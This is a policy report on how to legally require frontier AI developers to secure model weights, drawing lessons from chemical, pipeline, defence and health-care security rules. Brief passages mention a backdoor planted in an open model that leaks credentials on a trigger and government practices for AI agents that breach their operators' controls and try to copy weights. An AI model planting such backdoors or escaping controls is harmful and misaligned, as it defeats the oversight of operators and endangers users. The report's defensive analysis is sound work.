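After the attacks of September 2001, officials feared that terrorists would blow up a chemical plant or steal chemicals to make a bomb, and in 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The standards covered only sites that DHS classed as high-risk, mainly according to the type and amount of chemicals they held. By 2023, DHS had classed some 3,200 of about 45,000 sites with hazardous chemicals, or 7 percent, as high-risk.

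High-risk sites had to meet 18 standards in areas such as fencing, access, cybersecurity and staff checks. The standards specified results and let companies choose the methods. Each site wrote a security plan, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years to check that the site was following it. Inspectors found problems such as unmonitored alarm systems and missing background checks. CISA could order a company to correct a fault and, if it refused, fine it or close the site. Companies also received threat bulletins and quarterly briefings, some of them classified.

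The programme's most distinctive service was screening people against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see. According to a DHS letter that GAO reproduces, CISA checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, or about one in 38,000. The screening cost CISA roughly $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 for each match. The published figures do not show what happened to the 13, and a match does not prove that someone was planning an attack, though the screening was cheap if even one of them was.

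In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the expiring law behind the programme, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *230926 H R 4470 CFATS Reauthorization Senate* (2023), a letter in which the business lobby urged senators to do the same. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that Senator Rand Paul refused to agree before the deadline and said that "nobody will notice". The programme ended that month.

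Nobody can say with confidence whether Paul was right. As of June 2026, CISA had not assessed how the lapse affected security, and it no longer kept the old inspection data in a form that GAO could use. No terrorist has used an American chemical plant as a weapon since the lapse, but that doesn't settle the question, because none had done so before 2007 either.

Every chemical company and trade association that GAO interviewed called the loss of the screening the most significant challenge since the programme ended. In September 2026 GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary screening. DHS refused, citing the legal and practical difficulty of running such a scheme without the old regulations. Because the industry had received this intelligence together with a security obligation, it lost the intelligence when the obligation expired. If Congress wants AI developers to have vetting or threat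 briefings whatever happens to the rules, it should give those services their own legal authority.

### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

In May 2021 the criminal group DarkSide broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The hackers used a stolen password for an old remote-access account that required no second proof of identity. Colonial shut down the pipeline for about five days as a precaution, and petrol stations ran out of fuel. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

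The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipeline security. It relied on voluntary guidelines before the attack, then issued its first binding directive within three weeks. A later version, *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D*, keeps the first directive's three duties. Operators must report cyber incidents to CISA, name a security coordinator available to officials at any hour, and compare their practices with TSA's recommendations to find gaps.

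TSA could move so fast because Congress had already authorized it to skip public comment and cost-benefit analysis when transport security requires immediate action. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* quotes the law. No comparable law covers AI developers' own security.

TSA issued a second directive in July 2021. It required specific technical measures, a plan for responding to attacks and a yearly outside review of each operator's network design, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The notice also cites an alert that CISA and the FBI released the day after the directive, about Chinese intrusions into gas pipelines between 2011 and 2013. Publishing the evidence alongside the rule was sensible because it showed operators why they had to spend the money. But the government had left pipeline security to voluntary guidelines for the eight years since the intrusions.

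The technical measures were prescriptive, meaning they told operators what to do. Outcome-based rules state a result and let the company choose how to reach it. Mitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building. A prescriptive rule might require a fence, which makes little sense around an open campus. An outcome-based rule could let the university control the building's doors instead. But a security manager they interviewed liked prescriptive rules because they left no doubt about what a company had to do.

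Pipeline operators strongly disliked their security rules. According to The Record, the backlash forced TSA to allow more flexibility. One difficulty with detailed rules is that a measure designed for office computers, such as installing every update promptly, can interrupt the machines that control pumps and valves.

In July 2022 TSA rewrote the directive to be "more performance-based and less prescriptive" (Federal Register). Operators now had to achieve results such as keeping the pipeline running safely when hackers are inside the office network. They could install software updates according to risk instead of all at once. Each operator had to write a plan that named its own measures and get TSA to approve it (TSA, 2022). Approval makes the plan binding, so each company writes detailed rules that suit its equipment and inspectors can check whether it follows them.

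The arrangement depends on the competence of the people who approve the plans, and it requires a lot of paperwork. According to PolicyRisk, TSA expected about 100 respondents a year to spend a total of 80,231 hours on the directive and a related voluntary review. That is roughly 800 hours each, or 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. TSA keeps the plans confidential, so outsiders cannot judge their quality.

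TSA's emergency directives formally last one year, but the agency has repeatedly renewed them. Operators that plan equipment replacement over ten years have had to do so under these short-term rules. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule to replace the directives. Its *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review*, open for public comment until February 2026, still describes the mandatory requirements as part of the directive series.

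### Defence contractors and the paused certification

The rules for defence contractors most closely match the threat AI developers face, because the main worry is that foreign states will steal information. In 2016, for example, the Chinese businessman Su Bin pleaded guilty to helping hackers take data on American military aircraft from contractors' computers.

Defence contractors must follow security rules as a condition of their contracts. About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Any company that holds non-public contract information must follow 15 basic security requirements. A company that handles "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, must follow 110. For the most critical programmes, the Pentagon plans to add 24 more to defend against advanced attackers such as foreign intelligence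 services. Contractors must report cyber incidents within 72 hours. In return, they can get free security help from the NSA and join the Pentagon's exchange of threat reports.

The 110 requirements would not normally protect a frontier model. They cover information that a company receives from the government or creates for it, and the definition excludes what the company develops for itself. A developer could therefore protect the Pentagon's documents as its contract requires and still keep its model weights on a less secure system. Congress tried to close this gap with section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, which explicitly mentions model weights.

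For years defence contractors assessed their own compliance. Each contractor starts with a score of 110, subtracts one, three or five points for most missing security measures, and posts the result in a Pentagon database. The score can be negative. In 2020 the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would require many contractors to have an outside assessor confirm their score. It simplified the scheme in 2024 after complaints about complexity, and outside assessments were due to become a general condition of new contracts on 10 November 2026.

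On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC Phase II, the outside check on contractors' security, and ordered a 60-day review. The Department of War (which also still uses the name Department of Defense) announced the suspension in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), which blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026), a law-firm alert, stresses that the 110 requirements, the incident reports and the self-assessments all remain in force.

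Cost is a problem for small suppliers. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a congressional hearing on 18 November that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass an assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is almost $40,000 per employee. Witnesses blamed much of this on the Pentagon for marking too much information as sensitive, which forces companies to protect whole systems because of a few documents. Even before the pause, GAO had warned that there might not be enough private assessors to do the work.

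The review drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That support is unsurprising, since contractors have an interest in fewer inspections. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made the better objection that the scheme relied too much on assessing a company at a single moment. A company may pass an assessment and let its security lapse a few months later. By late October the task force had outlined some reforms, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported, but the pause was still in place at the November hearing.

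Some contractors are still pursuing certification despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey by Redspin, a company that carries out the assessments, in which 78 percent of respondents had a certificate or were still working towards one. Redspin has an interest in that finding, but it is plausible because large contractors can demand certificates from their suppliers whatever the Pentagon does.

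### Companies that assess themselves

The Pentagon created the certification because of a 2019 audit, in which its inspector general tested whether contractors were following the rules they had agreed to. The auditors picked 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, dropped 17 for reasons such as an expired contract, and examined the other nine.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found security deficiencies at all nine contractors it examined. The deficiencies included weak passwords, logins without a second proof of identity, known but unfixed software flaws, and sensitive data on unprotected portable drives. The Pentagon had no process for checking contractors' security, and its contracting offices did not always know which companies held sensitive information.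 In one case, classified material sat on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years.

The auditors found deficiencies at all nine companies, but they did not choose the companies at random, so the result does not give a failure rate for contractors as a whole. In a random sample, even one this small, the result would be strong evidence that deficiencies were common. If fewer than about 72 percent of all contractors had them, the chance of finding them at all nine companies would be below 5 percent (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). The audit does show that a company can sign a contract and complete a self-assessment and still have very basic faults.

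The audit also showed that officials can treat a minimum standard as a maximum. When the inspector general recommended passwords of at least 15 characters, the Pentagon's technology office replied that federal rules prohibited it from asking for more than they already required. The inspector general disagreed with that reading. This would be a serious fault in a rule for model weights, because attackers keep improving.

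In health care, a much larger industry, a 1996 law known as HIPAA requires more than a million hospitals, doctors, insurers and other organisations to protect patients' records. At first the health department relied mainly on the organisations' own assessments and seldom audited one without a complaint. When it began to audit a sample, it found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards, according to Mitch and colleagues.

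In 2024 the department's inspector general found that the audits had tested only 8 of 180 requirements. The number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. At one point, 60 investigators had to cover more than a million organisations, or about 17,000 each.

More recent evidence also casts doubt on self-assessment. In a survey by the consulting firm CyberSheath, only two-thirds of the contractors that had submitted scores in 2026 were very or extremely confident in them (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). In November 2026 two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had billed the government while missing required protections and reporting inaccurate scores. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the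 government did not have to identify a break-in. The False Claims Act, which punishes companies for cheating the government, thus gives contractors a reason to report their scores honestly. But the alleged failures went back to 2018, so a foreign intelligence service could have had years to exploit them.

Outside security checks can fail. In the payment card industry, researchers found that some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates. When the government's approval scheme for cloud services fell behind, some agencies used services that had not passed. Assessors also have a reason to be lenient with the companies that pay them. The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors of defence contractors, therefore made too strong a claim when it told the Pentagon that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification".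 It would lose its main business if the Pentagon disagreed.

Government inspectors can end up enforcing an outdated standard. In 2020 GAO found that DHS had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some companies told GAO that the guidance no longer applied to their systems. A plant inspected against that guidance could have passed without being protected against newer attacks.

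All this evidence is about whether companies followed the rules, and it does not show how many attacks the rules stopped. Mitch and colleagues reviewed these regimes and several others but could not firmly conclude which gave the best security, because companies publish so little about their security performance. An industry with a strict regime and few known break-ins may have good defences, poor detection or attackers who prefer other targets. The audits do support the narrower conclusion that many companies will fall short of a rule if nobody independent checks their compliance.

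### How AI developers compare

| Industry | Organisations covered | Pace of change | Asset to protect | Who is harmed | Main attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | More than 1,000 | Equipment lasts for decades | A working grid | Customers and neighbouring utilities | Foreign states, saboteurs |
| Chemicals (until 2023) | About 3,200 sites | Slow | Dangerous materials | People nearby | Terrorists |
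| Pipelines | About 100 | Slow | A working fuel supply | Fuel users | Criminals, foreign states |
| Defence contractors | About 200,000 | Mixed | Government information | The armed forces and the public | Foreign intelligence services |
| Health care | More than a million | Moderate | Patients' records | Patients | Criminals, curious staff |
| Frontier AI | A handful | New models every few months | A file that anyone can copy | People anywhere | Foreign intelligence services, criminals, insiders |

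Some of these failures are easier to avoid with frontier developers because there are so few of them. Sixty investigators cannot inspect a million health-care organisations, but 12 could be assigned to each of five developers. The shortage of assessors that worried GAO would be unlikely to occur. The main objection to defence certification, its cost to small suppliers, is also weak for the largest AI companies. Even the highest figure that the government cites for a small contractor, almost $600,000, is less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025. Cost still matters, however, because real protection against a foreign state would be far more expensive than a certificate, and a start-up close to the frontier might struggle to pay.

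The speed of AI development favours outcome-based rules, because a required result, such as stopping a particular kind of attacker, can stay the same while the measures change. If an AI rule had gone unrevised for as long as the chemical guidance, it would predate ChatGPT. TSA had to rework its pipeline rules within a year to make them workable, and AI developers' systems change much faster than pipelines. But outcome-based rules also give companies more room to do too little, so the regulator needs experts who can tell a good plan from a bad one.

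Congress and TSA acted after blackouts and empty petrol stations, which everyone could see. A theft of model weights may leave no sign, so the event that would persuade Congress to act might happen without Congress hearing of it. A regulator would also learn less from requiring AI developers to report incidents than it does from requiring pipeline operators to do so.

AI developers also lack the power companies' reason to want rules for one another, which is that a failure at one company can disrupt the others. A theft from Anthropic would not shut down OpenAI's servers. In this respect AI developers are more like chemical plants, whose security rules came from the government.

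None of these regimes shows that a private company can keep out a leading intelligence service. The defence rules come closest to having that aim, but the nine audited companies were failing at a much more basic level than OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulator could borrow inspections and approved plans from these industries, but it would have to develop most of the technical standard itself.

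## What a security obligation for AI developers would contain

A security obligation for AI developers must specify which companies it covers, what they must protect, how strong the protection must be, who checks it, and what happens to a company that falls short. A regulator could adopt inspections like those at nuclear plants and approved plans like those for pipelines, but without these specifics it would have no rule to enforce. Someone also has to run the scheme, though not necessarily a government agency.

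### Four ways to run the scheme

Mitch and colleagues sketch four arrangements, based on the American regimes they studied. In the strictest, Congress would pass a law binding every developer of high-risk models, including those that do no business with the government. A larger version of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would enforce the law. A five-member board, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval, would make the main decisions.

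Authorization for federal use would instead make security a condition of selling to federal agencies. A developer would have to pass an outside audit and renew its approval every couple of years. The required security would rise with the sensitivity of the government's data, from SL1–SL3 for personnel records to SL5 for secret and top secret material. No company could reach SL5 in 2024, so applying the top tier literally would leave the government without a supplier for its most sensitive work. But the approach does address a gap, because agencies can already use some frontier models through approved cloud services without the developers having to apply all the same controls to the networks where they build the models.

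Under industry certification, developers would form a consortium, write the standard themselves and submit to accredited outside auditors. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the audit results. The consortium's strongest sanction would be to withdraw a company's certificate and publish the reason. It could not fine members, because it would lack the government-granted authority that lets NERC, the power industry's standards body, fine utilities.

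The last arrangement is voluntary collaboration with no common standard. Agencies would share intelligence, lend their test teams and help write guidance. In October 2026, for example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents breach their operators' controls without being instructed to. Developers are not legally required to follow them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices advise companies to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights.

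Mitch and colleagues rate the four as follows. The last column reverses their scale, which scores how well each arrangement keeps the burden down.

| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standard | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
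| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgments, because nobody has tried any of the schemes on AI developers. They are also less precise than they look in the table. A more detailed comparison in the same study rates the burden of industry certification as moderate, because members would still have to meet the standard. The "high" rating for compliance under a government standard assumes that the regulator will have enough staff to check, which regulators in other industries often lacked.

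Mitch and colleagues advise choosing among the four schemes according to how severe the harm could be and how far market incentives already address it. They think a government-led scheme may be warranted if the harm could be catastrophic. Only that scheme can cover a developer that does not want to take part, so the rest of the design matters most for it.

### Which companies to cover

Lawmakers can decide which developers the obligation covers based on the amount of computing used to train a model, the size of the company, or what the model can do.

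Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is the easiest to check, because a company can estimate it before the run starts. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recounts that critics objected that cheaper computing would gradually bring ordinary models over the threshold. Lawmakers then added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

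The choice of compute threshold strongly affects which developers face which duties. As a rough estimate, if one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, one of 10²⁵ about $14 million, and one of 10²³ about $140,000. Mitch and colleagues' example tiers reserve the toughest duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and require yearly audits from 10²³ upwards. Developers of smaller models would register them, meet a basic standard and certify their own compliance. The tiers have no lower limit, so a graduate student who trained a small general-purpose model might have to register it.

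Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead, and suggest a trigger such as annual spending on AI research or on computing. They point out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing used to run it, which a count of training operations does not measure. Some of the relevant risks, such as careless handling of secret methods or sabotage by an insider, are not properties of any model. The argument applies especially well to weight security, because staff vetting, building security and much of the network serve all of a company's models at once. Switching the duty on and off with each new model would therefore make little sense.

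Most current proposals combine several tests to determine which developers are covered. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if it also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed covering companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million from AI, according to the broadcaster CNA.

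The differences matter most for companies that are neither giants nor small. The next table applies the tests to four imaginary ones.

| Company | California's main duties | Anthropic's test | Americans for Responsible Innovation's test | Mitch and colleagues' tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer: $20 billion revenue, model of 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered | Covered | Top tier |
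| Start-up: no revenue, $300 million on frontier training, $700 million on all research, model of 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Top tier |
| Software company: $600 million AI revenue, model of 10²⁴ operations | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Middle tier |
| Small laboratory: model of 10²² operations | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Bottom tier |

Revenue is a poor test of which developers the obligation should cover, and spending on computing is a better one. A start-up with little revenue could hold weights nearly as useful to a thief as the leading developer's, and it is likely to guard them less well while rushing to release its first product. A foreign intelligence service that found Anthropic too difficult would target the start-up next.

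Measured capability is the closest indicator of a model's danger, but nobody can fully test a model until it has been trained, and by then a thief may have had weeks to copy it. Capability tests are more useful for deciding how much protection a covered company must give each model. Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold later, as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

Thresholds also determine how far a rule shuts out small firms. The trade publication Forkast says Dario Amodei's plans for regulating AI would make compliance difficult and favour established companies. Mitch and colleagues report that many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees already see the government's rules for classified and defence work as a serious barrier. Anthropic has since raised its suggested revenue cut-off, which favours small firms. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, an earlier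 Anthropic proposal, gave an example of around $100 million, a fifth of the present figure.

A threshold of $100 million in yearly computing spending answers most of the objection about cost, because a company that can pay that much can also pay security engineers. A growing company would still face the problem of taking on hundreds of duties at once when it crossed the threshold. A grace period would help, but the company would hold dangerous weights in the meantime. Lawmakers could start the grace period when the company orders the computing for a large training run, so that most of the security work is finished before the weights exist.

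### Developers that publish their weights

A duty to keep weights secret makes no sense for a developer that publishes them. Once the weights are public, the provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable", according to a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

The security obligation could still apply to weights that a developer plans to publish, until the day of publication. The developer may discover in final testing that the model is too dangerous to release, and withholding it would do little good if someone had already copied the weights.

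Companies could also escape the rule by publishing their weights. A company that faced several hundred million dollars a year in security costs could avoid much of them this way, but foreign intelligence services would then get for free what the rule was meant to protect. Few companies that earn their money by selling access to their models would do this, but one that earns its money from advertising or chips might. A security rule therefore needs a companion rule on which models a company may publish. Forkast reports that Amodei opposes a ban on open models but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Current practice falls far short of that. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of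 the paper's four proposed evaluation standards, and most met none.

Developers of open models have a different security problem, which is tampering. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models. The altered model leaked a software project's credentials when a particular trigger appeared in its input. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures, which let users confirm that they have the file the developer published. A law could require developers of open models to sign their files, which would cost them very little.

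### What to protect

A frontier developer has many sets of weights besides the ones it sells access to. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on AI companies' internal models, describes models with no built-in refusals, which staff use to test the model's capabilities; models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, to study the problem; and models with extra hacking ability, for use by vetted defenders. These variants need little additional training, so a compute threshold cannot distinguish them from the safer public model, although a thief might prefer them.

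Some of these variants never go through a full evaluation, so the essay proposes that each company keep an inventory of them and use an automated process to decide which ones need evaluating. Riskier internal models would then get stronger protection than the company's best public model. This is a sensible use of money, since an internal model has fewer users and does not have to be available to the public over the internet.

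A rule also has to cover copies of the weights held outside the developer. Developers keep copies with cloud providers, and outside evaluators sometimes receive versions with the safeguards removed. Anthropic would require evaluators and other third parties with privileged access to protect that access according to the damage a compromise could do. Putting the duty on everyone who holds a copy of a covered model would be simpler and would keep a developer and its cloud provider from blaming each other.

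Anthropic would extend the duty to the machines that train and run models, to partners' access and to internal development processes. It would also have test attackers try to reach a developer's secret methods. Secret methods are harder to cover with a rule than a file of weights, because a company can practically be required to limit who opens its research code but not to control what its researchers say in private conversation.

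California's law requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Anthropic's framework would close this gap by treating the unauthorised removal of weights as a critical incident in itself, which the developer would have to report to the government within 15 days.

### Which level to demand

Until recently, a legislator who wanted to require SL3 had no detailed text to cite. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, comes much closer to providing one. It sets out 262 security controls adapted from NIST's catalogue for government computer systems. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible, and are meant to stop organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND expects that a company could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

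The full NIST catalogue has more than 1,000 controls, according to the software company GitLab (2026). RAND's adaptation is about a quarter as long and uses terms that federal auditors already know.

The NIST catalogue includes a control on account management. Applied to weights, it would require that every account able to open the file belong to a known person and have a manager's approval, that the account be closed when that person changes jobs, and that somebody review how people use it. Hackers got into Colonial Pipeline through an old account that nobody had closed.

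Encryption is another basic measure. In a list of controls for AI systems, RAND tells companies to encrypt weights and grant access to them by role. Encryption scrambles the file so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. But the chips need the unscrambled numbers to run the model, so the company also has to guard the key and the machines' memory. Under role-based access, a junior engineer who maintains the servers may be able to open the weights, but the head of sales cannot.

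In 2024 RAND urged developers to keep all copies of their model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one is about 18 percent with 20 copies and about 4 percent with four. This arrangement is less convenient for the company because teams have to share the machines that hold the weights.

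A fourth measure is to harden the interfaces through which staff and customers use a model, so that they return the model's answers but have no command for reading its weights. An intruder who takes over an employee's session can then ask the model questions but cannot download the weights through that interface.

In May 2024, RAND said these priorities were feasible within a year but not widely implemented. More than two years later, it estimates that reaching SL3 would take six to 12 months. The comparison is rough because the priorities and the SL3 measures differ, but technical difficulty is probably not the main reason for the delay.

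A prescriptive law could require a developer to remove a departing employee's access within one hour, which an inspector can check from the logs in an afternoon. An outcome-based law could require that no former employee be able to reach the weights. This also covers someone who left with a colleague's password, but the inspector has to attempt a break-in to test it. Mitch and colleagues would combine the approaches by requiring specific measures at roughly SL3 for every covered developer and specific outcomes, up to SL4, for those with the most powerful models.

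One proposed example of a required result is that the developer prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering its weights. "Prevent" is too strict because it would make every successful theft a violation, however good the defence had been. RAND's security levels more reasonably test whether a given class of attacker would probably fail.

GitLab's experience shows how a list of controls can go wrong. Its staff found that one entry in the catalogue, on account management, contained at least six separate tasks, with different tests and different people responsible. They also warn that too many controls can make a company less secure, because employees find ways around the ones that obstruct their work. Mitch and colleagues worry that companies with no stake in a government rule will do the minimum needed to pass.

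A list of controls would also need updating. The government standards that Mitch and colleagues hoped to build on are unfinished. In January, NIST (2026) was still asking for comments on how to adapt its catalogue of controls for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, a much narrower subject than securing frontier weights.

SL3 would be a modest requirement for the leading companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies roughly at that level already, and the Financial Times's sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it. Requiring SL3 would mainly bring weaker companies up to the leaders' standard and stop the leaders from slipping back. It would not keep out a capable foreign intelligence service, so the essay recommends about SL4 for internal models that are riskier than a company's best public one. A reasonable sequence would be SL3 for all covered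 developers within a year, then SL4 for the most dangerous models on a date the regulator announces well in advance. Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard for SL5, but few would propose making it compulsory yet.

The objection about China becomes stronger as the required level of security rises. President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). To address this risk, Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips and data centres at the same time, so that American companies have time to be careful.

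A rough calculation can test the objection that security slows developers down. Suppose security measures slow a developer's progress by 5 percent, or about two and a half weeks a year, and a theft would wipe out a nine-month lead. The developer would then save more time than it loses if the measures lower the yearly chance of theft by more than 7 percentage points. If they slow progress by 20 percent, they have to lower it by 27 points. SL3 could plausibly save time overall, but a nearly isolated network might not, unless the risk of theft was very high. The calculation leaves out the harm that criminals and terrorists could do with stolen weights, which strengthens the case for security at every level. It also assumes that a theft erases the whole lead, although the victim would keep improving its models.

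### How to check

Mitch and colleagues describe a government scheme in which a company first registers its models and assesses itself. The regulator assigns the company to a tier, and the company submits a security plan for approval. Inspectors then visit the site, interview staff and compare the plan with what they find. The company must report serious incidents within 72 hours and submit quarterly figures, such as how long it takes to detect an intrusion. NSA or CISA teams may stage attacks, and employees can report violations confidentially.

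Anthropic would rely more on the developer, which would regularly test its own defences and tell the agency what categories of problems it had found and how far the repairs had got. The agency could ask for detailed documents. Government teams would run their own tests later, as trials. Anthropic also wants independent evaluators to review each developer's risk assessments, but those assessments cover biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. The evaluators might consider weight security in passing, but the framework does not require them to test it. A developer's models could therefore get a favourable outside review even if no outsider had tried to break into the network that holds them.

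Documents alone are weak evidence. Mowshowitz, writing at thezvi, supports mandatory risk reports but cannot see how to specify them in a way that would stop a determined company from gaming them. He points to the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for California's law, and a company could likewise write a security plan just for the regulator. A company that chooses its own assessor can also look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the highly rated ones at random, which would work equally well for security auditors.

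The best protection against box-ticking is a simulated theft. A regulator could have the developer store a dummy file as large as the real weights and protected in the same way. A government team with an ordinary employee's credentials would then try to extract it. If the team succeeded, the developer would have to fix the route it used, even if all 262 controls were in place. If the team failed, that would be some evidence that the developer could stop attackers of similar skill, but not more skilled ones.

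Checking also creates a security risk, because every inspector or evaluator with deep access is another potential insider threat. Amodei wants evaluators to have access like an employee's. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have so far given them less, partly to protect their intellectual property. Security inspectors need less access than an employee. They have to see who can open the weights and try to break in themselves, but they do not need to read the research code or take a copy away.

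### How to punish

Under Mitch and colleagues' scheme, the regulator first issues a corrective action plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. The company is fined only if it misses the deadline. In their example figures, the fine is $100,000 to $500,000 for each documentation gap and $500,000 to $10 million for repeated failures to apply core measures. For a critical failure, the fine starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day.

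Suppose inspectors find that any of 300 engineers could copy a developer's weights to an outside server. The company lets the deadline pass and leaves the fault open for another 30 days. It owes

$10 million + 30 × $5 million = $160 million

To avoid ruining smaller firms, Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines, for example at 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days, and further delay would not increase its fines.

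The same company earns about $1.7 billion a month in revenue, so $160 million is a little under a tenth of that. If the repair would have delayed its next model by a month, and a month's lead over its rivals is worth more than $160 million, the company does better to pay. The lead could well be worth more, since large customers tend to move to the best model available. At its earnings in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would make $160 million in less than a day.

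The fine is weaker still because a company pays nothing for faults that inspectors never find or that it repairs by the deadline, so it can put off expensive work until inspectors find the fault. Congress could set the daily fine as a share of revenue. Ten percent of a day's revenue would be about $5.5 million for the company that earns $20 billion and $18 million for Anthropic. The fine would then grow with the company, though 10 percent might still be less than the lead is worth.

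Suspension is better suited to the problem. Mitch and colleagues would let the regulator halt training or deployment after severe or repeated violations. A company that gained a month by ignoring a fault and then lost a month to a suspension would be no further ahead. But a regulator might hesitate to stop America's best developer while Chinese companies carried on, and the company would know it. A narrower order, such as one forbidding the next large training run until the fault was fixed, would be easier to use. The regulator could also name the offender, as Mitch and colleagues suggest, but only after the repair, because an earlier announcement would alert thieves to the fault.

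### Who is asking for what

Several people and groups called for binding AI rules in 2026, but few of their proposals would set a standard for securing model weights. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which need testing before anyone may fly them. In June he proposed that developers "must have strong security standards that protect their model weights" and should also test their defences and work with the government against major attackers.

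Anthropic's framework, published with that essay, turns this into a duty to maintain a security programme "robust to external and insider threats and scaled to the consequences of compromise". This goes further than California's duty to publish, but it does not specify what level of attacker the programme must withstand, so the agency or a court would have to decide what "robust" means. The framework recommends fines, rising with global revenue, for companies that skip evaluations, fail to publish a safety framework or do not report incidents, but not for poor security. A developer that admitted to running a bad security programme might therefore avoid a fine, although it could be fined for lying about the programme.

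Under the proposal in Amodei's November essay, companies would have to assess their security risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, according to Mathur, and regulators could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. The law would also stop a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A company with poor security would lose time, which might be a stronger incentive than any fine. But the proposal is an outline, and how much it achieved would depend on the thresholds.

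In a letter to the administration, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers be required to pass a review before winning federal contracts, and that a permanent office in the Commerce Department enforce the requirements. The review would assess whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, but not how well the company guards it. Congress could add weight security to the review, but contracts give the government limited leverage over the largest developers. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, about what Anthropic earned every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. Federal approval may matter more for the confidence it gives banks and other cautious customers.

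Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, has called for a kind of requirement that, unlike a contract condition, would bind companies with no interest in selling to the government.

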